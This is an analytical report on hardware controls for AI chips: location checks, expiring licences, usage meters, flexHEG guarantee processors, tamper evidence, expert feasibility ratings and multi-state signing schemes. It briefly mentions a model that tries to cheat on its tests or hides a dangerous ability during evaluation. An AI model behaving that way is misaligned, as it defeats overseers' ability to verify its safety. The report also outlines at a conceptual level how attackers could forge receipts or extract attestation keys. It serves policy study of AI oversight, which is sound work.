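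In written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but says "no company alone can stop smuggling" and calls for cooperation with the government. Huang also says he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. This would still be true if a customer had deceived Nvidia, so it doesn't show that the company's checks worked. Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites, and it supports legislation to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis.

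### What lawmakers have not asked chips to do

None of these measures requires a chip to check what it is computing. The Chip Security Act concerns where a chip is, and the remote-access rule concerns who rents it and how much capacity they get. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence before connecting, but a licence doesn't reveal the workload either.

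The compute thresholds in American and European law come closer, but Ansari points out that they rely on figures developers report themselves. The remote-access rule formally removed one control on what chips produce, an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced.

Lawmakers have therefore started with the control that requires the least information about the workload. This suits their current goal of keeping chips out of China, but it would not help them enforce a limit on training runs.

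### What an attacker would have to break

Any of these controls would have to resist tampering, and the protection each one needs depends on what the chip has to keep secret or unchanged:

| Control | What needs protection | What an attacker gains from one broken chip |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's private identity key | A computer in a permitted place can answer for that chip |
| Offline licence | The usage counter, the throttle and the check for genuine, unused licences | That chip can run without permission |
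| Usage meter | The counter and the key that signs its readings | That chip's work can go uncounted |
| Content-level check | All routes for data and instructions, and the keys that sign receipts | False records can enter other chips' receipts |

With licences, usage meters and location checks, the damage grows with the number of chips an attacker breaks. Someone who wants 10,000 unlicensed chips has to defeat the control 10,000 times, unless the chips share a flaw that software can exploit. This is an obstacle, but it may not deter a large smuggler. If a technician needs two hours per chip, 10,000 chips would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work for one person. At $100,000 a year, the labour would cost $1 million, while the chips would be worth about $350 million.

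A content-level check that uses receipts can fail much faster. In the flexHEG design, each chip passes on a log of the work behind its data. An attacker with the signing key of a single guarantee processor might take a half-trained model, attach a log showing almost no previous work, and send it back to the other chips, which would then count from nearly zero. If each chip enforces its own allowance, an attacker would have to break thousands of chips to evade a limit on large training runs, as Petrie and colleagues expected. But a limit based on shared logs may be only as secure as the weakest device. Auditors could reduce the risk by re-computing samples and cancelling stolen keys.

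A proof gate has no signing key to steal, so an attacker would have to bypass the checker itself.

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary: commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. A company usually has contracts, staff and a reputation to lose, so a modest risk of discovery may deter it. A smuggling ring has less to lose and can hide the chips, but it probably can't afford a specialised laboratory. A state can afford one, and can also pressure manufacturers or steal an authority's signing keys. A location check that works against a cloud company might therefore be useless against a government.

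### The attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers broke the protections of trusted execution environments in widely used server processors. One team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, published an attack called TEE.fail in October. The team used physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They also showed that forged attestations could undermine the confidential computing mode of Nvidia's GPUs.

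Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical security around the machines would reduce the risk. These are reasonable answers for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre, because the bank mainly needs protection from other customers and remote attackers. They are much less reassuring for a regulator trying to restrain the machines' owner.

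The published attacks weaken attested tests of a model most, because a developer who can forge attestations could claim that a test ran on one model when it ran on another. Signed training records that rely on these processors have the same problem. A location check is safer if the GPU signs the landmark's challenge with its own key, since the researchers took their keys from the server's main processor. The attacks don't apply directly to the licence designs described earlier, which keep their counters inside the AI chip, but nobody has publicly tested those designs in a comparable way. The attacks don't affect zero-knowledge proofs, but these are still too slow for large training runs.

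### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that hardware controls don't need to be tamper-proof. In this view, they should meet a standard closer to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use seals and other measures to detect whether a country has interfered with nuclear material. Similarly, the other members of a treaty could treat a broken seal on an AI chip as a warning, and demand an explanation or stop honouring their own commitments.

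Random inspection works best if cheating requires breaking many seals. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 500 of them at random. If the country has tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one. If it has tampered with only ten, the chance is about 5%. Evading a licence or meter on a useful scale would probably require tampering with thousands of chips, but forging receipts might require tampering with only a few. Inspectors who rely on receipts would therefore need to examine a much larger share of the chips or use stronger enclosures.

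Inspections also have to be frequent enough for other countries to respond in time. If inspectors came every three months, a country could break the seals right after one visit and finish the 29-day training run in the earlier example about two months before the inspectors returned and discovered the breach.

Tamper evidence is of little use against an owner who doesn't mind being caught. Inspectors don't know where a smuggler's chips are or can't enter the site, so they won't see the broken seals. The smuggler has also already broken the law by moving the chips, so evidence of tampering would add little to the punishment. Tamper evidence is also of little use against a government that has decided to leave a treaty. Against these owners, the chip has to disable itself when someone opens it or depend on a licence that expires. The licence helps only if its counter survives the attack and nobody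 outside keeps renewing it.

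## Expert assessments of which control serves which policy goal

No law yet requires any of these controls on a chip, so nobody can measure how well they serve a policy goal. The published assessments are expert judgements, and several come from people who also design the controls.

### How the experts reached their ratings

The later assessments build on two American reports from 2024, RAND's working paper on offline licences and *Secure, Governable Chips* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Ansari cites the CNAS report's estimate that on-chip controls would take up to four years to develop and four more to spread.

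Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the United States and China might each check that the other was keeping an agreement. They chose three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not part of a large training run, and showing that a model test is authentic. They assumed that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They rated feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They called their assumptions very optimistic and had low confidence in most of their estimates.

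Aarne and Petrie organise their analysis by risk: malicious use, loss of control over AI, unsafe military AI, and upsets to the balance of power between states. For each risk, they consider whether only some chips or nearly all of them would have guarantee processors, and whether the processors would only report on work or also block it.

Ansari's review covers 20 mechanisms, including some that need no change to the chip, such as export controls and identity checks on cloud customers. It rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and judges how well each would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty with inspectors, and voluntary action by industry. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed about readiness, and acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of the public literature,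 not a formal survey of experts. None of the 20 mechanisms is a formal proof about a program. The one called "proof-of-training" produces a record that an inspector can replay.

| Mechanism | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | High, under 1 year |
| Locating chips by signal timing | Near-term | High, 2 to 4 years |
| Licences that the chip enforces | Requires R&D | Medium, 1 to 3 years (through firmware) |
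| Re-running parts of a training run | Requires R&D | Medium, 1 to 5 years |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | Medium, 2 to 5 years |
| Approving individual training runs or workloads | Speculative (if several parties must sign) | Medium, 2 to 5 years |

The two assessments rank the mechanisms similarly but disagree about how long they would take. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Ansari expects the most critical mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, including the time for new chips to spread. Most of the difference comes from Scher and Thiergart's assumption of extreme urgency. Without that urgency, Ansari's estimate seems more realistic.

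Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' records and identity checks may be enough for a domestic regulator, but a treaty between rivals would need meters, training records and off-switches that nobody has built to the necessary standard. There may also be a deadline, because regulators can impose these controls thanks to the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this advantage could fade by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view. Work that began in 2026 and took six to eight years would finish between 2032 and 2034. IFP proposes a three-year public programme of about $30 million to produce a mature prototype. If it succeeded, flexHEGs would move up one level on Ansari's scale, to "near-term".

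The agreement between these assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report, the early study of location checks and the flexHEG reports. Ansari's ratings draw on the same works, and Scher and Thiergart thank James Petrie and RAND's Gabriel Kulp for discussions or feedback.

### Matching controls to the six goals

The least intrusive control for a goal is the one that reveals the least about the chip owner's work and gives an authority the least power over that work.

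A regulator trying to keep chips from barred parties needs to know where the chips are but not what they compute. A location check, with a register of who should have each chip, can show that a chip has left the permitted area or stopped replying. Aarne and Petrie think this would deter buyers from reselling chips, because they could lose the right to buy more. It wouldn't deter someone who has already moved the chips out of the authorities' reach, and an expiring licence is more useful against that person.

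Licences also help with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". A government might move chips to a secret data centre and report them lost. If it could show that nobody had issued licences for them, other states could be more confident that the chips weren't running. But Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that a licence was never issued than to prove that one was. Location checks and licences both fail if a barred company rents chips in a permitted country, so regulators also need checks on cloud customers.

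Limiting the size of a training run is harder. Aarne and Petrie point out that good tracking of the chip supply is enough to cap a country's total data-centre computing. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, however, 5,000 H100s would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. Governments could prevent such runs by counting chips alone only if they kept nearly every owner below a few thousand chips. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several data centres of about this size could train one model together.

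They prefer to divide chips into small pods with slow outside connections, using ordinary network equipment that inspectors watch with cameras. This requires no access to anyone's code. For example, a pod of 128 H100s serving a model with 100 billion weights could process at most about 256,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, a connection of about 1 megabyte per second would be enough. Training the same model jointly with other pods would require exchanging updates of about 200 GB, and each would take more than two days to send over that connection. A pod training alone would need over six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

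The limit would also block lawful services that send images or video, and better training methods could defeat it. If developers could compress each update a hundredfold, sending one would take about half an hour. Ansari cites a decentralised training run that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 confidence in pods therefore looks too high for an agreement meant to last.

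The more durable option is to pass FLOP counts from chip to chip, as the flexHEG design would. This is more intrusive than a separate meter on each chip, because the log records which chips contributed to a result. But it reveals much less than a full check of the workload's contents, since it doesn't record the data or the program. It fails if the training uses chips outside the system, or if a small model learns from a larger one's answers and nobody counts the computing used to produce those answers.

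The simplest way to halt AI development is to cut the power, which inspectors could confirm by measuring a data centre's electricity use. Scher and Thiergart would reserve this for emergencies, because the same chips may be running valuable or critical services. Licences that expire can stop the AI chips while other computers in the building keep running. But a licence for general use covers both a hospital's model and a forbidden training run, so letting it expire stops both.

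A halt on development that leaves existing services running therefore needs more than a licence. The chips could fall back to a list of approved models, a content-level check, or companies could use chips that are good only for serving models. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such chips as medium, but they cite someone who trained a model on Amazon's Inferentia, a chip designed for serving. No form of licence would stop chips made without the control.

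Showing that a developer took a safety step, such as testing a model, requires a content-level check, which location checks, licences and meters don't provide. The check need not cover the whole of training. Aarne and Petrie suggest using flexHEG chips just to test finished models if there are only a few of the chips. The developer would also have to show that the model it later deployed was the one it tested. Scher and Thiergart propose running the model in a trusted execution environment during both testing and deployment, so that the hardware can confirm that the weights match.

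Such records could also make warnings more credible. A developer whose model tried to cheat on its tests might want to alert rivals, but Aarne and Petrie note that rivals could see an unverified warning as a trick to slow them down. A signed record would show what the model did. It would not help if the model had hidden a dangerous ability during the test, or if the parties disagreed about what counts as safe.

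No chip can detect a user's intent, so none of the four controls directly prevents misuse. The main exception is a chip that runs only approved models with their safeguards active. This is the most intrusive arrangement considered here, because owners could no longer run their own programs. A formal proof could strengthen it by showing that every answer passes through the safeguards before leaving the chip, though it would not show that the safeguards recognise every harmful request.

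This approach also depends on keeping the models off other hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect that regulators could exempt consumer graphics cards, although the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips. Someone who stole a model could therefore run it, or remove its safeguards, on a small cluster of consumer cards.

A guarantee processor can encrypt model weights so that only approved chips can read them. It would not have to analyse the model, because it could encrypt every large file that leaves. A cruder alternative is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At 1 megabyte per second, a model of 2,000 GB would take 23 days to copy, which would give the owner time to notice. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, but encryption would protect against this as long as nobody broke into one of the approved chips.

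| Goal | Least intrusive control that could suffice | Main case where it fails | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from barred parties | Location check, with a licence to disable missing chips | Remote rental | Signed reply and licence |
| Cap one training run | FLOP counts passed between chips | Chips outside the system | Signed record |
| Halt development | Expiring licence | Existing services must continue | Signed licence |
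| Show that safety steps were taken | Private test on an attested chip | The model hides an ability | Signed record |
| Prevent misuse | Chips that run only approved models | The model runs on other chips | Signed approval; a formal proof could help |
| Keep weights in place | Encrypted transfer between attested chips | An attacker breaks into one approved chip | Attestation |

None of the six goals strictly requires a formal proof about the workload. A proof would be most useful to an owner who wants to run a new program without seeking approval, if the rule is precise enough to write as a specification. Formal methods can also make the other controls more trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie consider the guarantee processor's firmware and circuit design well suited to formal verification, but not the physical defences around it.

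### Power over other people's chips

Licences and location locks give an authority discretionary control. Ansari cites warnings that governments could use such powers to suppress academic research or silence opponents, and that large AI companies could use the rules against smaller rivals.

One remedy is to require several states to approve important decisions. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* governments, *n* − *k* + 1 governments must refuse to sign to stop a chip. With five governments, that means five refusals if one signature is enough, three if a majority must sign, and one if all must sign.

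If chips accept a signature from any one of the five governments, owners are protected from a hostile government, but a halt requires all five to agree. Requiring all five signatures makes a halt easy, but it also lets any one government shut down a rival's data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states falling behind could use this veto to negotiate for a slowdown or a share of the technology. A compromise would be to accept any one signature for ordinary work and require all five for very large training runs, but the chips would then need a reliable count of the FLOP in each run.

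Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips with location locks could contact the servers anonymously, so that a server operator couldn't single out one owner. Chips could also trust servers in several countries. But anonymous messages don't show which chip is missing, so a regulator tracking smuggled chips would still need their identities.

Automatic rules treat owners alike, but whoever writes them can still favour some owners over others. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a majority of states passes a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. They therefore prefer that every major power in a small group sign each update. The drawback is that no new restriction can pass until the most risk-tolerant member accepts it.

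In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, the rules expire and the chips lock down if no update arrives in time, so a state could refuse to sign an update until it got its way. To prevent this, the scheme could require fewer states to sign when the existing rules are only being extended. But if one state could extend them alone, it might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three states had to agree, two could threaten to let the third's chips lock down.

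A state might also find a way around the rules and then block any change to them, leaving only its rivals restricted. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, since other states could respond as soon as they detected cheating. They calculate that even a 10% chance of catastrophe in an AI race could be enough to keep two rivals in an agreement. This assumes each values winning at no more than about 1.5 times the present balance of power, and cheating first gives at most a 75% chance of winning.

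A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on these values. If the present balance is worth 1, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If a government valued victory at 2, cheating would remain worthwhile until the chance of catastrophe exceeded one in three. Nobody can measure how a government values victory, so the result is a weak basis for trusting an agreement.

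Another safeguard is the baseline ruleset described earlier, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. They would let small clusters run any workload, up to roughly the amount of computing that malicious people could get from consumer chips anyway. This would protect individuals and small companies, but major powers would probably not accept it as their only guarantee, because that limit would exclude them from advanced AI development.

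Binding commitments, which owners make voluntarily for a fixed period, avoid giving outsiders power over the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that rivals renew their commitments well before they expire, so that a failure to renew gives warning. Rivals could also take turns committing small groups of chips, so that neither has to risk everything by trusting the other. But a commitment covers only the committed chips, so a state that meant to cheat could use others.

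### The sovereignty objection

A country that imports chips may not want foreigners to be able to switch them off. Ansari rates remote shutdown as technically in need of more research but politically speculative, because a few chip-producing states, led by the United States, would hold most of the power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

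Shared control only partly addresses this objection. Petrie and colleagues concede that states might see even internationally agreed rules as a violation of their sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one signature, but each would have little influence over its use.

Countries that make their own advanced chips could also gradually leave an agreement by producing unrestricted ones, which importers could not do. Importers would more readily accept chips used only for reporting, because nobody could disable them. Other states could still respond to a refusal to report by cutting off future supplies.

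### What the controls reveal

Location checks reveal roughly where a chip is, while licence requests and meters reveal how heavily its owner uses it. A guarantee processor has far deeper access because it checks the content of the work, but it might report only that the work complied with a rule. It can therefore disclose less to an authority than a monthly meter reading, as long as the owner trusts the processor.

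Experts disagree about how far verification can be reconciled with privacy. In an IFP essay, one of the flexHEG researchers argues that such hardware would end the choice between intrusive oversight and none. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification "fundamentally in tension". That is too strong in principle, because a zero-knowledge proof offers both, but it holds in practice for now. Those proofs are too slow for large training runs, and the hardware alternative requires trust that isn't yet justified.

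For vague questions, such as whether a developer trained a model safely, people would still have to examine the records. Petrie and colleagues suggest that inspectors do this in a supervised room and take away only what they remember. An AI system might eventually replace the inspector and report only its conclusion, but both sides would have to trust it.

A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a precise figure. Suppose a training run used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and a regulator may ask whether it used more than any threshold the regulator chooses. With ten well-chosen thresholds, the regulator could find the figure to within 1%. Aarne and Petrie note that owners would know what they were being asked and could refuse to answer. An agreement that fixed the questions in advance would protect owners better, especially if refusing carried a penalty.

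### Licences that depend on evidence

Combining controls can make up for some of their separate weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart suggest renewing a chip's licence only if it reports its location or activity, or shows that it has obeyed a limit. With a flexHEG, the process might work like this:

1. Before its allowance runs out, the chip signs a statement that it is in a permitted area and that no training run it has joined exceeds the agreed limit.
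2. The authority checks the signature and issues the next licence. It doesn't see the program, the data or the exact FLOP count.
3. If the chip can't make the statement, or its owner refuses to send it, the chip stops when the allowance runs out.

The licence solves the basic problem that an owner can simply stop reporting. The signed statement gives the authority a reason to grant or refuse the licence, so it no longer has to rely on tip-offs. The location check makes it harder for a front company to request licences for chips that are really in another country.

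The evidence has to be reliable enough for automatic decisions. One of the power monitors described earlier raised a false alarm about once every 8.8 hours, which would be about eight per chip over a 2.9-day licence. A rule that refused renewal after any alarm would therefore stop almost every lawful user. A FLOP count or a signed test result would be a better basis for renewal, while a power-monitor alarm could lead to an inspection.

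The authority could also abuse the scheme by demanding more evidence each time. Published conditions would limit this, particularly if the authority had to issue a licence whenever a chip met them. The licence would then work much like an automatic rule, and whoever set the conditions would hold the power. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar mixture, in which chips block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training and developers share verified test results for other powerful models.

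Before flexHEGs exist, governments could try a weaker combination of licences added through firmware and cameras that watch the chips for tampering. Scher and Thiergart think the licences alone would be very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass them, but might be effective with the cameras. They argue more generally that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. But a state would have to let foreign inspectors install equipment in its most sensitive data centres, which it might resist as strongly as a remote off-switch.
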